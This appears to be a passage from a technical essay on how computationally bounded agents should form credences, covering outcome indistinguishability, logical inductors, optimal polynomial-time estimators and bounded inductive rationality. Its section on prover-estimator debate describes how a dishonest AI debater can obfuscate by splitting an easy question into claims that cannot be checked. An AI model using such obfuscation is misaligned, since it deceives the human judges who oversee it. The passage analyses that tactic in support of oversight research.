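Let nature pick an individual $i$ at random and then an outcome $o^*_i$, which is 1 or 0. The true probability of a 1 is $p^*_i$, which may be 0 or 1 for everyone if the world is deterministic. A predictor $\tilde p$ gives each individual a credence $\tilde p_i$, and tossing a coin with that bias produces a simulated outcome $\tilde o_i$. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class $\mathcal A$ of distinguishers, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every $A$ in $\mathcal A$ satisfies

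$$\left|\Pr[A(i, o^*_i; \tilde p) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i; \tilde p) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

So every distinguisher must answer "yes" about equally often on real and on simulated outcomes. The $\tilde p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access the distinguisher has to the predictor itself. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, which they illustrate with a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival:

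- No access: the board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either real or simulated.
- Sample access: it also receives the program's forecast for that patient.
- Oracle access: it can also ask for the program's forecast for any other patient.
- Code access: it can read the program.

Oracle access is more powerful because the board can choose its questions after seeing the patient's file. If the board had to ask all its questions beforehand and could keep only a short summary of the answers, a distinguisher with sample access and the right summary built in could run the same tests.

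Stating this definition requires no conjecture, but applying it to a particular forecast, such as 1/2 for every hidden exponent, may require one.

### Calibration, and a test that it misses

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 70% chance of survival, about 70% survive, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Multicalibration also requires this within each of many subgroups, such as women over 60 or patients with a certain mutation.

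Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 patients a 50% chance of survival. Of the 800 city patients, 440 survive (55%), and of the 200 rural patients, 60 survive (30%). The forecaster is calibrated, since 500 of the 1,000 patients survive. A distinguisher that outputs "yes" only for rural survivors does so with probability 60/1,000, or 0.06, for a random patient with a real outcome. In the simulation, half of the rural patients survive on average, so the probability is 0.10. The distinguisher therefore has an advantage of 0.04, and the forecaster fails at any tolerance below that. Dividing the advantage by the rural share of 0.2 gives the forecaster's error for rural patients, 20 percentage points.

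Forecasts that are right on average for a group can still fail a test. Suppose the forecaster gives 100 of the rural patients a 50% chance of survival and the other 100 a 10% chance, using a rule unrelated to their health. The average is the correct 30%, so the same distinguisher no longer has any advantage. But a distinguisher with sample access can answer "yes" if the patient is rural, has a forecast of 50% and survived. About 30 of those 100 patients really survive, against 50 in the simulation, so the probability of a "yes" is about 0.03 for real outcomes and 0.05 for simulated ones.

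Dwork and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A forecast passes the no-access tests if it has the right average in every subgroup, and it passes the sample-access tests if it is multicalibrated. The converses also hold. The subgroups are about as easy to recognize as the tests are to run, and each translation between tests and subgroup conditions loosens the error tolerance somewhat.

### Correcting the predictor until no test succeeds

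The true probabilities $p^*$ pass every test, but they may be far too complicated to compute. Dwork and colleagues construct a predictor whose complexity does not depend on how complicated nature is. They begin with 1/2 for everyone and look for a distinguisher $A$ whose advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is its rate of "yes" answers on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones, they correct every forecast by

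$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \frac{\Delta}{2}\bigl(A(i,1;p) - A(i,0;p)\bigr),$$

cutting off the result at 0 and 1. Then they look for another distinguisher that succeeds against the corrected predictor. In the example with a forecast of 50% for everyone, the term in brackets is 1 for rural patients and 0 for city patients, and $\Delta$ is $-0.04$. The rural forecast therefore falls from 50% to 48%.

To see why this stops, consider the average squared distance from the truth, $\Phi = \mathbb{E}(p^*_i - p_i)^2$. Changing an individual's chance of a 1 from $p_i$ to $p^*_i$ changes the chance of a "yes" by $(p^*_i - p_i)$ times the term in brackets. The average of these products is therefore exactly $\Delta$. Multiplying out the square then shows that one correction lowers $\Phi$ by at least

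$$\Delta^2 - \frac{\Delta^2}{4} = \frac{3\Delta^2}{4} > \frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

Cutting forecasts off at 0 and 1 can't increase $\Phi$, because the truth lies between them. If everyone's forecast starts at 1/2, $\Phi$ starts at 1/4 or less. It can't fall below 0, so there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the maximum is 3,333.

If every rural patient's true probability is 30% and every city patient's is 55%, the first correction in the example lowers $\Phi$ from 0.0100 to about 0.0085. After 14 corrections with this distinguisher, the rural forecast is just under 35% and the advantage is below 0.01.

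This doesn't require knowing $p^*$, because past outcomes are enough to estimate how often a distinguisher outputs "yes". The number of past cases needed grows only logarithmically with the number of distinguishers. But finding a distinguisher that succeeds can take very long, since the simplest method is to try them all.

The resulting predictor needs more computing power than the distinguishers it has to pass. Dwork and colleagues measure computing power by circuit size, the number of logic gates a computation takes. If the distinguishers have circuits of size $s$ and either no access or sample access to the predictor, a predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to pass them. So the construction works against distinguishers with a fixed size limit, but it doesn't produce one efficient predictor that passes every efficient test, because some efficient tests always take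 longer than the predictor. A credence of 1/2 in a hard-core bit takes no computation, but it passes every efficient test only if the hardness conjecture is true.

### Why oracle access makes the standard harder to meet

With oracle access, the distinguisher queries the predictor, and the correction rule contains the distinguisher. If the distinguisher makes $q$ queries, each corrected predictor contains about $2q+1$ copies of the previous one. With ten queries, that is 21 copies after one correction and more than 9,000 after three. The final size is about $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. For code access, the best general bound is worse, with an exponent that grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

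Dwork and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if counting cliques is hard. A $k$-clique is a group of $k$ members of a network who all know each other. The assumption is that, for some constant $\alpha > 0$, no randomized algorithm counts the $k$-cliques in every network of $n$ members in time $o(n^{\alpha k})$, so the exponent has to grow in proportion to $k$. Dwork and colleagues then describe a source of questions about networks and a set of distinguishers that each run in roughly $n^3$ time. No predictor much faster than $n^{\alpha k}$ can pass all of them at a tolerance of $1/(100k)$.

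These tests can be both quick and demanding because each stage of questions builds on the one before. At each stage, the outcome is a yes-or-no fact, constructed with Goldreich and Levin's method, about the number of cliques of a certain size. Counting cliques of size $j$ directly would take a distinguisher too long. But $j$ times the number of $j$-cliques equals the sum, over all members, of the number of $(j-1)$-cliques among that member's acquaintances. For example, four people who all know each other form four triangles. Each has three acquaintances with three links among them, and $4 \times 3 = 3 \times 4$. A distinguisher can therefore check a count for size $j$ by asking the predictor about size $j-1$. If the predictor passed the tests for smaller cliques, its answers about them are mostly right, and a procedure by Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum corrects the rest. The predictor can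 therefore pass only if it is right about larger and larger cliques, although no distinguisher has to count them by itself.

The tests use random networks, although the assumption is about the worst case. Goldreich and Rothblum's procedure turns an algorithm that usually counts correctly on a certain distribution of random networks into one that works on every network, so the lower bound needs no separate conjecture about average-case hardness.

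### What the refutations of October 2026 change

One reason to believe the assumption about cliques was ETH, which implied that nobody can find $k$-cliques in time $n^{o(k)}$. A counting version of ETH implied the same for counting them. Lance Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity that the algorithm that refuted ETH also counts solutions, so the counting version has failed too. Dwork and colleagues also mentioned the k-SUM conjecture, which implies a similar bound. Its first case, the 3SUM hypothesis, is among the conjectures that Fischer (2026) lists in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* as refuted within weeks.

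As Fortnow also pointed out, the failure of ETH does not make its implications false. Fischer gives the time for detecting $k$-cliques by fast matrix multiplication as $n^{\omega k/3}$, where the exponent $\omega$ is now known to be at most 9/4. The time is therefore at most $n^{3k/4}$, with an exponent still proportional to $k$. Fischer's new algorithm also counts cliques in hypergraphs, whose links can join three or more members, and its exponent is proportional to $k$ as well. These results don't refute the assumption, but the arguments that derived it from better-known conjectures no longer support it. The main remaining evidence is that people have looked for a much faster algorithm without finding one, and this is weaker evidence than it was before AI systems began overturning such conjectures.

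Dwork and colleagues also state a sharper bound, which assumes that matrix multiplication gives the best possible exponent. This version may already have been refuted, since *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a paper titled "The *k*-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good".

Their main conclusion could rest on a weaker assumption. They want to show that the time a predictor needs is not bounded by any fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time and $1/\varepsilon$. This would follow if the exponent for counting $k$-cliques grows without limit as $k$ grows, even if it grows much more slowly than $k$. A similar conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], rules out any algorithm that finds $k$-cliques in time $F(k)n^c$ with the same $c$ for every $k$. ETH implies this conjecture, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) now assumes it directly. The conjecture covers only deterministic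 algorithms, so the lower bound for predictors would need a somewhat stronger version.

Dwork and colleagues prove another lower bound from the assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no efficient randomized algorithm. The refutations of October 2026 don't affect this assumption. If it were false, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomized algorithm, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is much slower than that. But this bound is weaker, because it applies only at tolerances that shrink as the questions get longer and because nature's rule takes exponential time to compute.

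The conjecture about discrete logarithms excuses a bounded agent's credence of 1/2, while these conjectures excuse its failure to pass strict tests. If counting cliques is easy, the agent loses part of that excuse, because it could then pass the tests that Dwork and colleagues built from cliques. But this would not show that every set of efficient tests with oracle access has an efficient predictor.

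Dwork and colleagues' policy advice depends on the same assumptions. They argue that anyone auditing a risk-prediction program, such as one used by a court, should be able to query it as well as read its past forecasts. Their evidence is that some predictors that take little compute pass every quick sample-access test but fail a quick test with oracle access. If the clique assumption fails, BPP ≠ PSPACE still supports this, though only for very small advantages. The refutation of ETH has no practical effect on such audits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

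### Forecasters who know nothing

Statisticians and economists had long been asking whether a test can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. In their version, a forecaster announces a chance of rain every day and passes or fails the test based on the record of forecasts and weather. Someone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, should rarely fail. Philip Dawid suggested in 1982 that forecasts should at least be calibrated, and checking calibration is a test of this kind.

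Dwork and colleagues recount a theorem about all such tests that Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003. If a forecaster who announces the true probabilities always has at least a 99% chance of passing, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also have at least a 99% chance by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature moved first and the forecaster saw its probabilities, the forecaster could pass by repeating them. A minimax theorem shows that the order of moves makes no difference, so some random strategy works whatever probabilities nature chooses. The proof does not show how to find that strategy.

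Outcome indistinguishability avoids this problem because it compares the forecasts with nature as it actually is. For example, a distinguisher can check whether it rains equally often on weekends and weekdays. Sandroni's theorem does not cover this check as a test, because a forecaster who announced the true probabilities would fail it in a place with wetter weekends. The check is still a valid distinguisher, because the forecasts pass if real and simulated weather give the same answer. To pass many distinguishers, a predictor generally has to learn something from real outcomes.

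Sandroni's theorem also sets no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing time. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra describe a linear-time test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving a hard computational problem.

Factoring gives an example. Let the weather on the first 2,000 days spell out a number $N$ in binary, with rain as 1, and let the next 1,000 days spell out a number $r$. A forecaster fails the test only if $N$ is the product of two primes, $r$ is the smaller one, and the forecasts together gave the digits of $r$ a probability below 1%. Someone who announces the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because for each $N$ only one $r$ can lead to failure, and it does so only if its probability is below 1%.

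An ignorant forecaster has to pass even when the sequence does consist of a product $N$ of two large primes followed by the smaller prime. To pass, it must usually give the smaller prime's digits a joint probability of at least 1% after seeing $N$. Anyone could then factor $N$ by sampling digits from the forecaster's probabilities, checking by division whether the result is a factor, and repeating this up to a few hundred times. So a forecaster that passes this test efficiently on such a sequence either knows something about nature or can factor efficiently. Concluding that it knows something about nature requires assuming that factoring is hard.

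### A debate in which neither side can find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies outcome indistinguishability to the supervision of AI systems. In AI debate, two systems argue about a question too hard for a human judge. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other attacks one of those claims, and they continue until the judge can check what is left. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into claims that nobody can assess.

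Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and one of two debaters insists that it is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is composite. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which one to attack.

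In the new protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. The prover, Alice, breaks the question into claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten in the same way, he will probably be off by one point in the next round.

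The proof works in general because of outcome indistinguishability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can find probabilities whose simulated answers Alice cannot tell from the true ones with an advantage above $\delta$. He corrects his probabilities whenever Alice would succeed, much as in the construction for predictors. His strategy is a circuit of size $O(q2^{3q}/\delta^2)$ that can consult Alice's strategy at each gate, where $q$ is the number of claims per round. The circuit size grows very fast with $q$, so $q$ has to stay small. But Bob needs no hardness conjecture, because he only has to withstand Alice, not every efficient critic.

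Even an honest Alice wins only with arguments that small doubts about each claim cannot overturn, because Bob can be slightly doubtful about all of her claims. If two thirds of the studies on a drug show that it works, doubts of a few percent about each study hardly affect what the majority shows. But if an argument needs all of 100 steps to be correct, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call arguments that withstand such small doubts stable. Their original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. An honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice when her argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones.

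### Is surviving the tests enough?

The main objection to the standard is that a forecast can pass weak tests and still be wrong. In the hospital example, the corrections stop when the rural forecast is almost 35%, although the true figure is 30%. Dwork and colleagues accept that their method can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient test would detect. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) explain in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the best distinguisher's advantage never exceeds the predictor's average error, $\mathbb{E}|\tilde p_i - p^*_i|$, and equals it if the class contains every possible distinguisher. An error larger than the tolerance therefore goes undetected only because the class lacks some distinguishers.

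A defender can reply that nobody ever observes $p^*$, so a critic with limited time has no other complaint to make. Dwork and colleagues consider a stricter standard, in which a distinguisher receives the real outcome along with either the true probability or the forecast, and should not be able to tell which. If nature is nearly deterministic, passing even one very simple distinguisher requires forecasts almost equal to the true probabilities. If nature is also pseudorandom, no efficient predictor can meet the standard. On the principle that ought implies can, the standard then doesn't apply to bounded agents.

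A small average error is also not always the right aim. Hu and colleagues imagine a lender's algorithm that is 99% accurate for most borrowers but predicts that nobody in one minority will repay. The minority makes up 10% of borrowers, and 40% of them would repay. The algorithm's overall error rate is only about 5%, but it is wrong about every reliable borrower in the minority. A distinguisher that looks at repayments in that group would detect the problem. A forecaster with a larger average error could be preferable if it passed this test.

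The reply is convincing as long as the critic has the same data and no more computing time than the tests allow. With better data, the same forecasts may fail. Dwork and colleagues note that a person's DNA does not determine whether they will repay a loan, so forecasts that pass every test based on DNA could fail tests that use bank records. A critic with more computing time or a better algorithm may also find an error that the tests missed. In both cases the agent's credence may have been reasonable, but that doesn't make it accurate.

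The tolerance allows errors even without a better critic. If a group makes up 0.5% of all patients, a distinguisher that looks only at that group has an advantage of at most 0.005. At a tolerance of 0.01, the forecasts for these patients could be completely wrong and still pass. To guarantee that the group's average forecast is within five percentage points of the truth, the tolerance would have to be 0.00025. That would raise the limit on the number of corrections from 3,333 to more than five million, so someone with limited computing time has to decide which small groups are worth testing.

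## Which standards can be stated and met without any conjecture?

Dwork and colleagues' predictor passes every test up to a fixed size, but not every efficient test. Three other standards each cover an infinite list of competing strategies at once, and it has been proved without any conjecture that some reasoner can meet each standard. One standard applies to prices of mathematical sentences, one to estimates of the answers to randomly drawn questions, and one to choices between bets. Conjectures matter mainly for predicting which numbers the reasoner will arrive at.

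### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In Garrabrant and colleagues' market, traders buy and sell shares in sentences, at prices that stand for credences. A share might cost 40 cents on some day, and it is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover keeps publishing theorems. By day $n$, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

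A trader is a program that computes its orders for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. Since nobody knows yet which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that makes the published theorems true and respects "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

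Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and the prover publishes the sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than 5 dollars at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day, so its total profit grows without limit. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If one sentence costs 20 cents and another 30 cents, and the prover shows that at least one of them is true, a trader can buy a share of each for a total of 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least a dollar.

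Garrabrant and colleagues call a computable sequence of prices a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. To prove that one exists, they first look for prices at which a single trader cannot gain. The proof uses a continuous rule that raises the price of every sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of every sentence it sells, keeping prices between zero and one dollar. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. An algorithm can approximate such prices by trying rational numbers until the trader's possible gain on day $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, which keeps the total gain below one dollar.

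This works only if the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues require that of every trader. Otherwise a trader could use a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. The trader would profit at any price by buying the sentence if it is below 50 cents and selling it otherwise.

They then combine all efficient traders into one. They list the traders, make a copy of the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars for every whole number $b$, and multiply that copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$. Together, the copies can lose at most 2 dollars. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, so could the combined trader, but the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader gains less than a dollar. The proof uses no assumption about which problems are hard.

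Some useful properties follow from the logical induction criterion alone. For example, if each day ten sentences assign the values 0 to 9 to a new unknown digit, a logical inductor learns to make their prices add up to about a dollar, because a trader could otherwise buy or sell all ten for a sure gain. Similarly, if a program efficiently writes down one theorem a day, the price of the day's theorem approaches a dollar, even if the prover needs far longer to reach the proofs. But these results don't imply that each of the ten sentences about a digit should cost ten cents.

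### What 10% for a digit of pi depends on

To get the figure of ten cents, Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for a sequence of sentences to look random. A weighting gives each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. An efficient algorithm must be able to work out the weights, which may depend continuously on the market's prices so far. Let $\theta_i$ be 1 if the $i$th sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for every such weighting,

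$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p.$$

In a pseudorandom sequence of sentences, no efficient method can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. The theorem is that if an efficient program can write down the sentences and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches $p$.

To see why, suppose that the price keeps falling below $p$ by at least some fixed amount. A trader can buy whenever this happens, never holding more than one unsettled share. Its purchases form a weighting, so a fraction $p$ of its shares pay a dollar. Each share cost at least that fixed amount less than $p$, so the trader's profits grow without limit, which the criterion rules out.

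The usual illustration, the claim "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7", does not work if taken literally on day $n$. A trader with time polynomial in $n$ can compute the $n$th digit and write down whichever is true, the claim or its negation. This produces an efficient list of theorems, whose prices must approach a dollar, so for large $n$ a logical inductor is nearly certain about the $n$th digit by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ in their formal example. The Ackermann function grows so fast that, in its usual version, $\mathrm{Ack}(3,3)$ is 61 but $\mathrm{Ack}(4,4)$ is too large for anyone ever to write out in full.

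The prices of these claims are known to settle near ten cents only if the digits meet two conditions. First, with all days weighted equally, exactly a tenth of the digits at these positions must be 7s in the long run. Even a proof that a tenth of all digits of pi are 7s would not establish this, because the positions $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ are a vanishing share of the total. Second, because weightings can use the market's prices, the digits must be hard to predict even with help from the logical inductor, which has far more computing time than the traders. Without assuming either condition, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that no weighting finds a lasting bias, meaning that the weighted average of price minus truth comes back arbitrarily close to 0 again and again.

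A weighting's access to prices matters for the hidden bits of one-way functions. Suppose that the sentences concern discrete logarithms, with a longer prime each day. Perhaps no efficient trader can predict the answers, but a logical inductor with time for an exhaustive search could know them and price every sentence correctly. The theorem then doesn't apply, because a weighting could get the answers from the prices. No trader could exploit correct prices, so the criterion allows them, and it may also allow a price of 50 cents for every sentence. Unlike the scoring argument for efficient agents, the criterion therefore doesn't single out 1/2.

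Some sequences look unpredictable but have no stable frequency. Suppose the parity of one late digit of pi determines whether the next 10 sentences are all true or all false, the parity of another does the same for the 100 after that, and so on. The fraction of true sentences then keeps rising and falling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for such cases. They consider only weightings that put a limited total weight on the sentences between one day and some much later day. If the sentences show no bias under any of these weightings, the price still approaches 50 cents.

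### The most accurate efficient estimator

Logical inductors must assign a probability to every sentence, including some that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) covers only questions drawn from a given probability distribution. Kosoy finds it much less clear that a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows in advance how long it would take to settle a bet on it.

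A bet on whether the license plate number 7614829 is prime is easier to settle. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime ($1/\ln 7614829 \approx 0.063$). Quickly ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds 0.063 to 0.06 and gets 22%.) For someone who can't do more in their head, "prime" is a good bet at ten to one, even though the number is composite (271 × 28,099).

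In the general definition, $f(x)$ is 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An efficient algorithm $P$ is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if every other efficient algorithm $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(P(x)-f(x))^2 \le \mathbb{E}(Q(x)-f(x))^2 + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $k$ sets the size of the questions and $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible, so it shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$. This is close to MacFie's definition of a rational plausibility function.

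Two optimal estimators $P$ and $Q$ must nearly agree on average. Their mean $M = (P+Q)/2$ is also efficient, and multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}(M-f)^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(P-f)^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}(Q-f)^2 - \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}(P-Q)^2.$$

Neither $P$ nor $Q$ can be worse than $M$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so $\mathbb{E}(P-Q)^2$ is at most $4\varepsilon$. $P$ and $Q$ can still differ completely on a few rare questions, so Kosoy describes optimal estimators as unique only up to an equivalence relation.

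The errors of an optimal estimator also have almost no correlation with anything that an efficient algorithm can compute. Let $S$ be an efficient algorithm with values between −1 and 1, and let

$$c = \mathbb{E}\left[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x)\right].$$

If $c$ were well away from 0, replacing $P$ with $P - cS$ would lower the average squared error by at least $c^2$. So for any estimator within $\varepsilon$ of the best, $c$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The improved estimator needs a rough value of $c$ for each question size. Short advice can supply this value in a few extra bits that depend on the size but not on the question, and Kosoy's theorem covers estimators with such advice. Kosoy uses the term "orthogonality" for the condition that $c$ is always close to 0.

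Orthogonality is outcome indistinguishability in another form. The advantage of a distinguisher $A$ is, up to sign, the average of $(f(x)-P(x))(A(x,1)-A(x,0))$. An efficient estimator with the orthogonality property therefore passes every efficient distinguisher's test.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. If two claims can't both be true, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate for the claim that one of them is true, provided that both estimators have the orthogonality property. Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for "B" gives an optimal estimate of A among the cases where B holds, as long as B is not too rare. This is compatible with the result that one-way permutations force some efficient agents to violate Bayes' theorem, because the agent in that result conditions on a single output out of $2^n$, which is too rare for the division rule to apply.

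Kosoy uses one-way functions to show that the definition also covers some problems with no efficient solution. If one-way functions exist, a constant estimate of 1/2 is optimal for some hard-core bits. Without such an assumption, it is difficult to show that any particular estimator is optimal, because that requires proving that no efficient algorithm does better.

### Estimators with and without advice

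Kosoy's two general existence theorems avoid this difficulty because they don't identify the final estimates in advance. One theorem covers every problem and every distribution, but its estimator relies on advice. For each question size and time limit, the advice is the most accurate program below a certain length that runs within the limit. The estimator is therefore optimal almost by definition, and an agent usually cannot find the advice.

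The theorem needs a looser sense of "almost as good" than a negligible difference, because a rival with polynomially more time might do noticeably better. Such improvements must be rare. If each time limit in a series is the square of the one before, the best possible error starts at 1/4 or less and can't fall below 0, so at most 25 steps can lower it by 0.01 or more, however long the series is. Kosoy counts an error as small enough if it is no larger than an improvement of this kind.

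The other theorem is more useful to an agent. It covers problems for which an efficient program can generate practice questions together with their answers, or with guesses that are right on average. Discrete logarithms are an example, because anyone can choose $x$, compute $y$ and note which half of the range $x$ is in. Kosoy's estimator generates practice questions, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and answers the real question with the program that had the smallest squared error. If the limit is 20 bits, it tries about two million programs on $20^4 = 160{,}000$ practice questions. The length limit grows only logarithmically, so the total work stays polynomial. The estimator needs no advice if the generator needs none.

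An agent can follow this procedure without any belief about whether discrete logarithms are hard. If they are hard, no efficient program does noticeably better than one that always prints 1/2, so the estimates end up near 1/2 on average. If a fast program for discrete logarithms exists, the procedure will find one that works about as well once the limits on length and time are high enough.

### Bets on the digits of pi

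An agent also has to act on its beliefs, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for its choices. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the reward for one option might be the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi, and the reward for another might be 0.6 for certain.

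Oesterheld and colleagues compare the agent with a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for it. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

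In one series of bets, the agent chooses in round $t$ between a reward equal to the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi and a known amount $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends $x_t$ and promises a reward of exactly $x_t$. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, the rewards exceed this promise on average, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least about 1/2. To earn as much as it estimates, the agent then has to take the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and take $x_t$ when it is above 1/2.

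The guarantee about $x_t$ requires no conjecture. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can identify an option worth at least a certain amount in each round, the agent will earn at least that much on average. Their guarantee about the digits requires the digits to be unpredictable within the agent's own computing time, not just the hypotheses'. The agent decides when to test a hypothesis, so if it could predict the digits, it could test the hypothesis that favors them only when the digit is 0 and wrongly reject it.

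The agent doesn't lose by this if the digits turn out to be predictable. Suppose the certain amount is always 0.6 and half the digits are 1s. If nobody can predict the digits in time, the agent learns to take the certain amount and averages 0.6. If one of the hypotheses computes the digits correctly, the agent averages at least 0.8, since it could get 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but a small allowance lets it bid again later.

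The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. If they run in time proportional to $t^2$, it can run in time proportional to $t^2 \log\log t$, or with an even slower-growing factor. It can't run as fast as they do, because then some hypothesis could simulate it, promise a reward of 1, and recommend an option the agent does not choose. As long as the agent kept facing real choices and estimating rewards below 1, it would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

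### What it costs to do without conjectures

A similar argument shows that no logical inductor runs in polynomial time, whether or not P = NP. If one did, a trader could compute the day's prices before placing its orders, and the continuity requirement would no longer restrict it. It could take a sentence that is true exactly when that sentence's own price is below 50 cents, compute the price, and place a fixed order to buy if it is below 50 cents and sell otherwise. By waiting for the prover to settle each bet before making the next, the trader would limit its risk and gain at least 50 cents on every bet.

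The known algorithm is much slower than this argument requires. It tries one set of rational prices after another and checks each against all the relevant assignments of "true" and "false". Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal".

A more serious problem is that the criterion constrains prices only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. It could price every sentence at zero on each of the first trillion days and still meet the criterion.

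Nobody can compute how long to wait for good prices either. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every price below a dollar, a deadline after which the theorem's price always stays above that level. Someone could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is ever too low after one of its deadlines. A theorem has a proof, and its price is never too low after a deadline. The price of any other sentence approaches a limit below a dollar, so the check eventually finds a price that is too low. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no logical inductor has computable deadlines of this kind.

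The existence proof does contain a weak guarantee for finite times. The combined trader gains less than one dollar, and its members lose at most 2 dollars between them. Any one member's scaled-down gain is therefore below 3 dollars, so the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars can gain up to $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the 20th trader on the list with a budget of one dollar, the limit is about 6.3 million dollars. If it gained ten cents per bet, it could win about 63 million bets before the guarantee required the prices to improve.

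Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can learn faster, but it has to divide an allowance among the hypotheses. In their example, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$. If the tenth hypothesis wins no auctions in the meantime, it needs about $5 \times 10^{22}$ rounds to save enough for a bid of 1/2. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{t}\,i^2)$, it would need only about 800 rounds, but the limit on the agent's average overestimate after a million rounds would rise from about 0.00002 to 0.003. Even with this larger allowance, the millionth hypothesis might have to wait $6 \times 10^{22}$ rounds, and there are more than a million 20-bit strings that could be programs.

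Logical induction sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can achieve, whereas hardness conjectures do provide limits of that kind. It also gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task will need. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists both gaps as work to be done on the theory.

### Does so slow a reasoner show what a bounded agent ought to believe?

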